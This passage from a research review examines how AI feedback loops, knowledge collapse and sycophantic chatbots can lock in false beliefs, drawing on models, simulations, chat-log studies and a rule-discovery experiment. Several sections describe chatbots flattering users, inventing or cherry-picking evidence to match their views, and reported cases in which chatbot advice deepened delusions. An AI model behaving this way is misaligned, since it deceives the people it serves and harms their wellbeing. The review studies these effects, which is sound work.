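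The proof uses a scale on which the right answer to each question is 1 and people without information start at 0. If the consensus under the global AI gives the hospital staff a weight of x, it ends at x on the hospital question and 1 − x on the jobs question. The errors are then 1 − x and x, which add up to 1. The errors with local aggregators add up to less than 1, so the global AI must have a larger error on at least one question.

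This argument assumes that the AI uses the same training weights for every question and treats people who know nothing about the hospitals as if they believed the answer was zero. An AI that gave more weight to hospital staff on hospitals and to factory workers on jobs would work like two local aggregators in one. Language models probably do some of this already, since most of the text about a subject comes from people with some interest in it. The result is a better argument against keeping each source's weight the same across topics than against having one large AI.

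### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models people who receive a steady supply of evidence but misjudge how much they have. In the model, N agents estimate an unknown number μ. In every round, each agent makes a new measurement with independent random error. An agent's private belief is the average of its own measurements, while its aggregate belief also takes into account what other agents report.

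Each belief has a precision, which is the inverse of its variance and measures how confident the agent is. When a Bayesian combines independent estimates, the precisions add up, and each estimate counts in proportion to its precision. Let p(t) list the precisions of the agents' private beliefs and q(t) those of their aggregate beliefs. Then

q(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + W q(t)

where W is the *trust matrix*. Its entry w_ij is 0 if agent i ignores agent j, 1 if i takes j's stated precision at face value, and somewhere between if i discounts it.

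One agent is now an AI, and the other N − 1 are its users, who don't talk to each other. The AI trusts each user to the degree λ₁, and each user trusts the AI to the degree λ₂. They all mistakenly treat each other's reports as independent evidence. For example, a user named Ruth tells the AI what she believes, and the AI becomes a little more confident in that belief and passes it on to all its users, including Ruth. She counts it as support from a third party, reports her increased confidence to the AI, and the cycle repeats.

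The condition for lock-in comes from following some precision x around this loop. If the AI has x, each user adds λ₂x to their own precision. The AI then adds λ₁λ₂x from each of its N − 1 users. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies x by

(N − 1) λ₁λ₂.

Each trip takes two rounds, so the growth factor per round is the square root of this number. That square root is also the largest eigenvalue of W, called its spectral radius. If it is below 1, the echoes die away and everyone converges on μ. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially, while genuine evidence grows only linearly.

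With 100 users and one AI, N is 101 and the condition for lock-in is 100λ₁λ₂ > 1. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, each need only exceed 0.1, so lock-in can occur even when the AI and its users discount each other's confidence by almost 90%.

If both are 0.2, the number is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so a measurement counts four times as much after each trip around the loop. A measurement that arrives one trip later counts a quarter as much because it has missed one multiplication, and one that arrives ten trips later counts about a millionth as much. The errors in the first two rounds of measurements keep about 75% of the weight forever, and evidence from the thousandth round makes practically no difference.

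The theorem must be about the aggregate beliefs, although it is printed with the symbol for private beliefs. The proof in the appendix deals with aggregate beliefs, and private beliefs always converge to the truth because each is an average of a growing number of independent measurements. In the paper's numerical tests, the group approached the truth when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ was 0.9 and settled on a wrong value in every run when it was 1.1.

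"Wrong" here means only that the estimate never becomes exactly right. If only the 100 users make measurements and trust is 0.2 both ways, the final error is typically 5 or 6% of the error in a single measurement, because the users' early errors mostly cancel out. The group ends up close to the truth but far too confident. This overconfidence would matter much more if the early evidence shared a bias, as the first reports about a new disease might, or if the true value changed later, because by then the group would be unable to respond.

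The threshold also depends on how the AI combines its users' reports as their number grows. If trust stayed the same as the user base grew, a system with a billion users would cross the threshold when λ₁ and λ₂ were each 0.00003. Qiu and colleagues concede that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. If the AI averaged its users' reports instead of adding them up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would occur only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Lock-in at such low trust therefore requires an AI that treats its users more like independent witnesses, and no one has measured where real training methods fall between averaging and adding.

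### What checking and awareness would change

Fresh evidence would help in one of the two models but not in the other. In the model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, nobody can take new measurements after the start. Suppose instead that everyone gave 5% of the weight in each round to a new, unbiased measurement and split the rest 80 to 20 between other people and the AI. If the people and the AI all started with the same error, only about 3% of it would remain after 100 rounds with ρ at 0.5. Old errors fade because the weight people give the AI is fixed in this model.

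With ρ at 0.95, about 35% of the error would remain. Slow updating preserves good early evidence but also delays the correction of early errors. The published model doesn't show this delay because no new evidence arrives in it.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, people already check for themselves in every round, but this doesn't correct their beliefs, because each new measurement is weighed against echoes that have been growing exponentially. Checking would help only someone who kept their own results separate from everything the AI had told them. In the example with trust at 0.2, even this person would need roughly a thousand measurements before their own average clearly contradicted the consensus.

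Partial awareness of the loop has a similar all-or-nothing effect. In the same example, users who suspected an echo and halved their trust in the AI, from 0.2 to 0.1, would still be above the threshold. To get below it, they would all have to cut their trust to below 0.05, or more than three quarters of them would have to ignore the AI completely. Developers could achieve the same result by training the AI to discount repeated reports.

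In the model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, awareness of the loop can make the outcome worse if it spreads unevenly. If only the majority learned about the loop and stopped using a fast AI, while the minority relied on the AI almost totally, the result would be the worst row of the first table. If everyone stopped, the majority's weight would return to 78%, because people would still be double counting opinions heard from one another.

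Neither model describes people who can tell a good answer from a bad one by trying it out. Both also leave out the AI's ability to tailor its answers to a particular user, which simulations of one person talking to one agreeable chatbot include.

### A simulation with a hundred language models

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play members of the public, and another copy play an authority. The agents started with opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, on four topics, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, the authority saw the group's opinions and gave its own, and the agents then revised theirs.

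Opinions became less varied on all four topics. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with opposite extremes at each end, and the groups ended up near 0.1 or 0.9. The result held across eight runs. On one topic, opinions that had started in two camps were almost identical after 200 rounds.

The instructions to the models made this outcome likely. The authority had to choose one of the opinions already in the group, so it could never add a new one. The agents were told that the authority was an expert and that they had to take an unambiguous stance. No agent received any evidence during the simulation, which Qiu and colleagues say a more realistic version should change. Most of the topics were matters of judgement, so the simulation couldn't test whether a group would settle on a factual error. It does show that the loop can produce near-unanimity among language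 models without any equations forcing it to.

### What a year of chatbot messages shows

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop among real people in WildChat, a set of conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's GPT models. They analysed 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. Using language models, they extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts in users' messages are all unrelated and 0 if they are all the same. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts that had most to do with morality, politics or religion.

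A feedback loop should reduce diversity over time. For these value-laden concepts, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant.

A new version of a model is usually trained on more recent human data, so each change of version should also speed up the loss. Qiu and colleagues tested this with a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before a given date and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes abruptly at that date. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, shouldn't cause an abrupt change on that day.

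The data covered three version changes, and the trend in value-laden diversity turned downwards at each. But for the last GPT-3.5-turbo version, the result was not statistically significant on four of the six measures, and one of those four pointed towards more diversity.

A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, language and time. All six estimates of the effect of a new version were negative, but only two were statistically significant. The estimate for the main measure just missed the usual cut-off (p = 0.07). The six estimates come from overlapping data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies.

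Even if the drops are real, a feedback loop may not be the cause. A new version can also differ in its abilities, its style and what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could change what people ask. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why diversity dropped, and they call for randomised experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run.

A loss of diversity is also different from a false belief. The measure records which subjects people mention, and somebody who asks whether vaccines cause autism mentions the same concepts as somebody who insists that they do. People could all hold the same false belief while asking about a wide range of subjects. A group also loses diversity of opinion when it learns the truth, as happened when almost everyone came to accept that the Earth goes round the Sun. To find lock-in, researchers would have to track what people believe about questions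 with known answers and see whether contrary evidence still changes their minds.

### When people stop producing evidence

Even if AI spreads no errors, it could also weaken a society's ability to correct itself by giving people less reason to find things out. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model this possibility in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult patient learns about that patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. An AI that gives an accurate recommendation for the patient saves the doctor this effort, but the doctor then no longer adds to medical knowledge.

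General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, so a decline in either one reduces the other. If the AI's advice is accurate enough, and people cut back their effort sharply enough when AI improves, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. More accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. The paper considers deliberately making AI advice less precise, but finds that better sharing of what people discover always helps.

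The people in this model update correctly and know how little they know, so they end up ignorant rather than wrong. But such a society would produce little independent evidence that could expose errors from other sources. In the terms of *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, new measurements would dwindle while people and AI kept repeating existing beliefs to each other.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) criticize this result in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, stressing that it depends on how strongly people reduce their effort as AI improves, which nobody has measured. They illustrate this with a simplified version of the model in which general knowledge loses a fixed share of its value every year and human effort replenishes it. If the loss is 5% a year, knowledge settles at the level where new contributions equal 5% of the total. If contributions then fell permanently by a quarter, knowledge would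 eventually fall by a quarter too. Whether it fell further would depend on how much the loss of knowledge discouraged further effort.

They also object to the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge itself. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar mention that AI has already advanced science in protein design, and in an extension of their model they let AI generate some general knowledge. Knowledge then falls to a low level instead of vanishing. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for assuming that people within a generation are identical and that generations never overlap. He argues that including older people who pass on what they know would change the model's conclusions about stability.

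The best evidence for the model's mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. This shows that people moved much of their problem-solving out of public view, but they may have solved just as many problems and spent the time they saved on harder questions. Kallel and El Louadi say that the model's central mechanism would fail if people routinely put that time into work that adds to public knowledge.

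Other models combine people's choices with a decline in the AI's quality. Generative models can lose variety and accuracy when they train on the output of earlier models, which is called model collapse. In Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, a better AI attracts more users, whose AI-generated work then degrades the next AI. The effect on welfare depends on the severity of the collapse and the strength of people's remaining incentive to do the task themselves. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that a variety of language models reduces the narrowing of ideas, which is consistent with the case for using several aggregators rather than one.

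In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that the ability to copy others with little effort need not make a population better off, a result now called Rogers' paradox. Copying is an advantage while most people learn for themselves, but as copiers multiply they increasingly copy outdated information, until copying is no better than learning for oneself. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation of this paradox in which people can also copy an AI that tracks the population's average. The paradox persists with the AI, but disappears if people can go back and learn for themselves when an answer they copied from it fails. This kind of independent checking requires people to notice the failure, which is easier with a program that crashes than with a false belief about history.

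## Simulations of a Bayesian user and an agreeable chatbot

In the last section's models, an AI tells everyone the same thing. A chatbot can also adapt its answers to each user. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated how this affects a user who updates by Bayes' rule. They wanted to explain reports of "delusional spiralling", in which people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot.

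### The reported cases

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues take both cases from press reports. They also cite the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who feel harmed by AI, which had documented almost 300 cases. Press reports linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

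*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 such users and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The trade publication PPC Land reports that an analysis of Brooks's logs, which Florida cited when it sued OpenAI, found agreement in 86% of exchanges and flattery in 91%.

These records can't show how common spiralling is, because nobody knows how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm. The 19 users came forward through a support group, journalists and a survey about harm, and Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusion. There is also no comparison group, so the chatbots may have flattered other users just as much. The logs also can't show whether the chatbots caused the delusions. People have long worked radio and television into delusions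 they might have had anyway. A simulation can't show this either, but it can vary the amount of flattery while keeping everything else the same.

### One round of conversation

Suppose Ruth is unsure whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are. Each round has four steps.

1. Ruth states a view, which the simulation draws at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so with probability 70%, and otherwise says that they are dangerous.
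2. The chatbot privately draws two data points, such as two news headlines. Each is favourable to vaccines with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous.
3. The chatbot reports one headline. With probability π it gives whichever reply will most strengthen the view Ruth has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it truthfully.
4. Ruth updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

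The chatbot isn't told whether vaccines are safe, and its only aim is to validate what Ruth says. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that π is between 50% and 70% for leading models. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations with Claude about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These percentages are of conversations rather than replies, so they don't estimate π directly.

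Ruth started each conversation at even odds on whether vaccines are dangerous and talked for 100 rounds. The simulation ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. A conversation counted as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if Ruth's confidence that vaccines are dangerous ever reached 99%.

The headlines behave like flips of the heads-coin from earlier sections. If Ruth believes the chatbot is impartial, each favourable report multiplies her odds on safety by 1.5 and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. She becomes 99% confident in the falsehood once unfavourable reports outnumber favourable ones by twelve, because that requires odds of 99 to 1, and 1.5¹² is about 130 while 1.5¹¹ is only about 86.

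### A user who takes the chatbot at its word

In the first set of simulations, Ruth did not suspect the chatbot of flattery. Chandra and colleagues compared a chatbot that invents headlines to please her with one that invents them at random and one that reports only true headlines but selects the one she would like. Her log-odds follow a random walk, so one can calculate approximate rates of spiralling from the settings alone.

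| What the chatbot does when it isn't impartial | π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents headlines to please | 0.7% | 31% | 50% |
| Invents headlines at random | 0.7% | 5% | 23% |
| Selects true headlines to please | 0.7% | 5% | 15% |

Even an impartial chatbot occasionally misleads Ruth, through an unlucky run of headlines. In the simulations, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot at every positive π tested, starting at 0.1, for both kinds of flattery.

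When the chatbot always invents headlines to please Ruth, the truth has no influence, so she is equally likely to become sure of either answer. Her final opinion matches the first one she expressed about three times in four, so Chandra and colleagues slightly overstate the link when they say that the outcome follows her first opinion. Inventing headlines at random does less damage because they don't follow her beliefs and so don't reinforce an early mistake.

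The selective chatbot never says anything false. While Ruth is at even odds, 60% of its reports are favourable, as they would be if it were impartial. But if she comes to believe that vaccines are dangerous, it can report an unfavourable headline whenever at least one of the two is unfavourable, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. With π at 1, once her confidence in safety falls below about 29%, the reports move her further from the truth on average.

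A user who has wrongly become sure that vaccines are dangerous would have trouble noticing that the chatbot isn't impartial. If vaccines were dangerous and the chatbot impartial, she would expect 60% of reports to be unfavourable, and she sees 64%. Over a hundred reports, that difference is smaller than one standard deviation. A user who has correctly become sure that vaccines are safe has more reason to be suspicious, because she expects 60% of reports to be favourable and sees 84%.

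### When the false belief would last

A run counts as a spiral even if Ruth later recovers. We can test whether a false belief could lock in by supposing that she is already nearly certain of it and working out which way the next report moves her on average. Bohren and Hauser apply this test to groups.

With the inventing chatbot, a user in this state gets a favourable report with probability 0.6 × (1 − π), which is below one half when π exceeds 1/6. With the selective chatbot, the probability is 0.6 − 0.24π, which is below one half when π exceeds 5/12 (about 0.42). Below the threshold for her chatbot, Ruth would eventually find the truth if she kept talking, so the extra spirals at π = 0.1 are temporary. She may stay wrong forever if π is above the threshold, and the estimate of 50% to 70% is above both thresholds.

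Her starting belief matters even more. With an inventing chatbot and π at 0.5, Ruth's chance of spiralling is 31% if she starts at even odds, 78% if she starts 77% sure that vaccines are dangerous, and under 4% if she starts 23% sure. Chandra and colleagues report that a higher prior on the truth lowers all the rates without changing the relative patterns. This holds for moderate increases, but a large enough one reverses the pattern. If Ruth starts about 1% sure of the falsehood, her chance of spiralling is roughly 2 in a million with the same inventing chatbot and 4 in 100,000 with an impartial one, because the inventing chatbot mostly tells her that she is right.

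The model therefore explains how someone who is unsure becomes convinced better than it explains how Torres came to believe in a false universe, which he presumably thought very unlikely at first. Perhaps such beliefs develop in smaller steps, each plausible after the last, but the model can't represent those steps because it has only one question with two possible answers.

Because this kind of flattery strengthens whatever view each user already leans towards, it also divides a population that starts undecided. A whole society could settle on one error this way only if most of its members already leaned towards it, or if something else pushed them all in the same direction.

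### Whether the misled user is an ideal Bayesian

In these simulations, Ruth applies Bayes' rule correctly but gives zero probability to the chatbot being sycophantic. Because her model is misspecified, the convergence theorems don't guarantee that her beliefs will converge on the truth, and Berk's theorem shows that such a learner can become certain of a falsehood. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the same explanation in a similar model and tests it with a rule-discovery experiment. In that model, a rational user goes wrong because she treats the chatbot's examples as independent evidence, when the chatbot generated them on the assumption that her hypothesis was true.

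Testing whether an ideal Bayesian is vulnerable requires a user who knows what the chatbot might be doing. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated an informed user, who understands how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies and starts out thinking every value of π is equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about vaccines and about π.

This user does much better than the naive one. On average she learns roughly how sycophantic the chatbot is, and if it is very sycophantic, her belief about vaccines stays near 50%. According to PPC Land, the axis on the chart of her spiral rates stops at 1.5%, compared with 60% for the naive user. But with the inventing chatbot, her rate is still significantly above the impartial baseline when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. It declines from about 0.6 onwards, as the flattery becomes obvious. When she talks to the selective chatbot, which combines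 her awareness with the chatbot's truthfulness, the rate keeps rising with π and is significantly above the baseline from 0.2.

Now suppose Ruth knows that the chatbot invents pleasing headlines half the time. She says that vaccines are dangerous, and it agrees. It would agree with probability 0.8 if they were dangerous and 0.7 if they were safe, so her odds for "dangerous" should rise by a factor of only 8/7, or about 1.14. Disagreement should change her odds more, by the full factor of 1.5 toward "safe", because the chatbot disagrees only when it is being impartial.

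She has to learn π from the same conversation, which is difficult. If vaccines are safe and π is 0.5, the chatbot agrees with 70% of her statements that they are dangerous. It would also agree with 70% if they were dangerous and π were 0.25, so she can't distinguish the two cases by repeating that statement, however many replies she gets. She would also have to say that vaccines are safe, and the chatbot would agree with that 80% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second. But in the model she states each view in proportion to her confidence in it, so the surer she becomes that vaccines are dangerous, the less often she says they are safe.

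In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) suggest that real users deliberately start several separate conversations from an undecided position, with a slightly different lean in each. If the chatbot supplies conflicting evidence across the conversations, it may be sycophantic.

### The 1-in-99 limit

There is a limit to how often an ideal Bayesian can become certain of a falsehood. Imagine that Ruth has a great many such conversations, in which vaccines are dangerous half the time and the values of π occur as often as she expects. Consider every conversation in which she reaches 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous. Because her model is right, she is correct in at least 99% of them, so for each false certainty there are at least 99 true ones. The true ones can occur only in the half of conversations where vaccines really are dangerous. The false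 ones therefore make up at most 1/99 of the other half:

P(she ever reaches 99% for the falsehood | vaccines are safe) ≤ prior odds of the falsehood ÷ 99.

With even starting odds, this is 1 in 99, or about 1%, no matter how long the conversation lasts or how the chatbot picks its replies. The naive user's 31% and 50% are possible only because her model is wrong.

The limit applies to the average over Ruth's prior on π, so the rate at a particular π can be higher. For example, the limit would allow a rate of 10% across a tenth of the range if the rate were zero everywhere else. The limit is therefore consistent with the simulations, in which moderate flattery misleads more people than flattery so heavy that they detect it. It also offers little protection if real chatbots cluster at a level of sycophancy that users consider unlikely.

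Sycophancy can slightly raise Ruth's rate of false certainty even when she knows π exactly and makes no mistakes. With an impartial chatbot, her odds change by a factor of 1.5 at each step, so she crosses the 99 to 1 threshold at 130 to 1, and her chance of a false certainty is at most 1 in 130, or 0.77%. With a known flatterer, most of the steps that bring her to the threshold change her odds by a factor of only 1.14, so she crosses it at odds closer to 99 to 1. Given enough rounds, her chance of a false certainty rises towards 1 in 99.

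The limit also suggests another explanation for the most surprising result, that the selective chatbot misleads informed users more often than the inventing one. Chandra and colleagues surmise that selection leaves fainter statistical traces than invention. That is plausible, but an informed user may also learn more from the selective chatbot. She learns nothing from a chatbot that always invents, so once she realises that it does, she never becomes certain of anything. She can still learn from one that always selects, because it can contradict her only if both headlines do. A user who learns more will more often reach 99% confidence, and in a small share of those cases she will be wrong. The spiral rate alone can't show whether a user is more deceived or better informed.

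Chandra and colleagues stress that small rates matter at scale, and quote OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. An increase of 0.1 percentage points over the impartial baseline would mean a million more cases if a billion people each had a long conversation about a claim they initially gave a 50% chance of being true. For an informed user who initially gives the falsehood a 1% chance, the limit is about 1 in 9,800. For one who initially gives it a one-in-a-million chance, the limit is about 1 in 100 million, or ten people in a billion.

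The paper also treats the ideal Bayesian as an upper bound on how robust people can be, but this doesn't follow for spiralling, because someone who ignores chatbots never spirals, however badly they reason in other ways. Real people who notice a chatbot's flattery don't always become more sceptical, either. In studies that the paper cites, some trusted the chatbot less, while others accepted the flattery or even liked it. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on.

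### Persuading a judge who knows the method

Chandra and colleagues compare their informed user to the judge in *Bayesian Persuasion*, a 2011 paper by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In its main example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. It therefore incriminates 30% + 70% × 3/7 = 60% of defendants, exactly half of whom are guilty. The judge convicts them all, even though he knows how the investigation works and that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

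*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the general framework. A sender and a receiver share a prior, and the sender commits to a rule for choosing signals before seeing the facts. The receiver knows the rule, sees the signal and updates. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) restates Kamenica and Gentzkow's central theorem, which turns the sender's problem into a choice among distributions of posterior beliefs that average to the prior. In the example, the judge ends up assigning a 50% probability of guilt to six defendants in ten and zero to the rest, which averages to the prior of 30%.

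The same constraint produces the 1-in-99 limit. A persuader trying to maximize how often Ruth becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous would always send a warning if they were dangerous, and would send the same warning one time in 99 if they were safe. A warning would then make her exactly 99% sure. So the limit is the best that even a skilled, deliberate persuader could do.

The comparison is loose in other ways. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, whereas the chatbot has no preferred answer about vaccines. The judge knows the rule exactly, while Ruth has to estimate π. The prosecutor gains so much because the judge will convict at 50% certainty. If the judge required 99%, the prosecutor could convict only about 30.3% of defendants, hardly more than the share who are guilty. Similarly, someone who cancels a vaccination on a mild suspicion is much easier to persuade than someone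 who waits until they are sure.

### Other sources and later models

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* points out that the simulation reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question and leaves open how often spirals happen to real people. In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) object more specifically that earlier models, including their own, leave out everyone except the user and the chatbot.

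Outside sources would make a large difference in the original simulation. Suppose Ruth also reads impartial headlines and gives them the same weight as the chatbot's. If the chatbot invents pleasing headlines half the time, a false belief can no longer lock in once she reads more than two outside headlines for every reply. If the chatbot always selects true headlines that please her, three outside headlines for every two replies would be enough. This assumes that the outside headlines don't come from another chatbot that flatters her and that she keeps reading them, which may not hold for someone like Torres, who had cut ties with his family.

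*Teacher Knows It Best* places users in a social network where each person's belief moves towards those of their neighbours. Without help, the simulated network stays in a false belief. When a few well-connected people, the "teachers", learn the truth and keep passing it on, the whole network eventually follows. If the teachers start with a strong enough false belief themselves, a few who change their minds quickly help more than many who change slowly. But the equations make this recovery almost inevitable, because the teachers' log-odds in favour of the truth grow at a constant rate forever, which steadily increases their pull on everyone else.

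The earlier model in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* concerns one user, who isn't a Bayesian. Her log-odds H for the false belief drift back towards zero when she is left alone, while the chatbot's flattery pushes them further out. If she has no initial bias, the equation is

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H,

where r sets the speed of the drift back and a combines the strength of the flattery with her liking for it. If a is below 2r, she returns to even odds. Above that, she settles on one side or the other. With r at 0.5 and a at 2, for example, she settles at about 90% confidence.

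Steady outside evidence has a threshold effect. In this example, if the evidence pushes her towards the truth by less than about 0.9 per unit of time, her confidence in the falsehood falls, but never below 79%. A stronger push makes the false belief collapse. A chatbot that selects true evidence to suit her is harder to counter, because the evidence is part of the flattery. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking the chatbot's sources independently. In another extension, which they credit to Gallacher, the chatbot adjusts how sycophantic it is according to how satisfied the user is, and this speeds up the spiral.

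The chat logs suggest a further change. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model to about 390,000 messages from 19 users. In the model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with time. The model fitted significantly worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the person. People affected the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's effect on them was weaker and lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its own later ones.

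The simulated chatbot has no such memory. If Ruth changes her mind, it starts flattering her new opinion in the next round. A chatbot that stuck to its earlier statements would slow her recovery from an error. The simulation also keeps π constant, whereas *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests newer chatbots on real users' conversations, finds that several of the behaviours linked to spirals become more common as conversations get longer.

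In an older simulation, from *Technological folie à deux* (2025), the user's paranoia and the chatbot's also increased each other across 300 runs. In real logs, though, the order of messages can't prove causation. A person who is sleeping badly, for instance, might write more delusional messages and also prompt the chatbot to produce them. Mehta and colleagues say that the best test would be an experiment that varied the chatbot's behaviour, but that trying this with delusions would be unethical.

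## Experiments on how people's beliefs change with AI

Researchers can safely test how an agreeable chatbot affects people's beliefs by choosing a harmless subject. Batista and Griffiths used a number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They first worked out what should happen to a user who updates correctly but mistakes the chatbot's examples for a fair sample.

### Evidence made from the user's own guess

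After seeing some initial data d₀, the user assigns a probability p(h | d₀) to each hypothesis h. The user then draws a guess h* from these probabilities and tells it to the chatbot. An honest chatbot would ignore the guess and pass on data from the real process. The sycophantic chatbot generates an example d₁ as though the guess were true, with probability p(d₁ | h*).

Before anyone knows which guess the user will state, the probability of getting the example d₁ is

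Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀), summed over all guesses h*.

This is also the probability that the user gave to seeing d₁, so Bayes' rule divides by the same quantity when the user updates. The two cancel when we average the user's new belief over all possible examples:

E[ p(h | d₀, d₁) ] = Σ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀), summed over all examples d₁.

The average belief of a large population of such users therefore stays where it began, however many rounds they play.

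Suppose a coin is either a heads-coin, which lands heads 60% of the time, or a tails-coin, which lands heads 40% of the time. Many users are each 60% sure that it is the heads-coin, and a chatbot makes up flips to match whichever coin a user names. If 60% of users name the heads-coin and the rest name the tails-coin, 52% of the made-up flips are heads. The users expected that rate from the real coin, so their average belief stays at 60%, whichever coin is real.

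Each user still becomes more certain, because someone who keeps receiving examples generated from h* will become convinced of h*, just as someone who receives honest data becomes convinced of the truth. In the coin example, 60% of users end up certain of the heads-coin and 40% end up certain of the tails-coin, whichever coin it is. The average belief does not change, so these shifts would not show up in a survey that recorded only the average.

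This chatbot is milder than the one in Chandra and colleagues' simulations that made things up and always chose the most pleasing reply. It sometimes produces an example that counts against the user's guess, as the real process would if the guess were true, but the user still can't learn the truth from its examples.

### A rule about three numbers

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Most of them tested only sequences that fitted their guess. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would try 8-10-12, learn that it followed the rule, and never discover that the rule was "increasing numbers".

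Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even" and had GPT-5.1 choose the sequences. They recruited 557 people online to play three rounds. In each round, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, and the later sequences depended on which of five groups they were in.

| What the AI did | Participants who found the rule |
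|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% |
| Chose even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instruction about which sequences to choose | 11.8% |
| Chose even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no special instructions (default GPT) | 5.9% |

The clearest difference in discovery rates was between random sequences and the default chatbot, at 23.6 percentage points (p < 0.001). Confirming sequences led to fewer discoveries than disconfirming ones, as the researchers had also predicted, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043).

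Contradicting people helped much less than ignoring them, probably because a contradiction can rule out one guess but leave similar ones possible. The sequence 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but is consistent with "evenly spaced" and "increasing". A random sequence such as 48-6-20 refutes all three.

Participants' confidence changed much more than how often they found the rule. Between the first and third rounds, confidence rose by 9.5 points among people who saw confirming sequences and by 5.4 points among those who used the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming sequences and by 56.8 points with random ones. Among people who never found the rule, confirming sequences raised confidence by 10.5 points. Seven in ten people in the random group also failed to find the rule, but most of them learned that their first guess was wrong.

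The confirming sequences all obeyed the true rule, so nobody in that group received false evidence. The choice of examples probably mattered more than flattery. The group that received praise found the rule twice as often as the default group, though with about a hundred people in each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People who were stumped may have been more likely to drop out, which would make random sequences look more helpful than they were. But if a similar share gave no final guess and all of them would have failed, the random group's discovery rate would still be about 25%, four times the default group's. If none of the missing people had changed their confidence, the average fall in confidence would still be about 48 points.

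The puzzle was abstract, the typical participant finished in 5.4 minutes, and little was at stake. Participants also couldn't test sequences of their own, so the AI controlled all their evidence. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can mislead people by choosing examples to suit them, but it doesn't show how often this happens when people can get evidence elsewhere.

### Politics, quarrels and everyday choices

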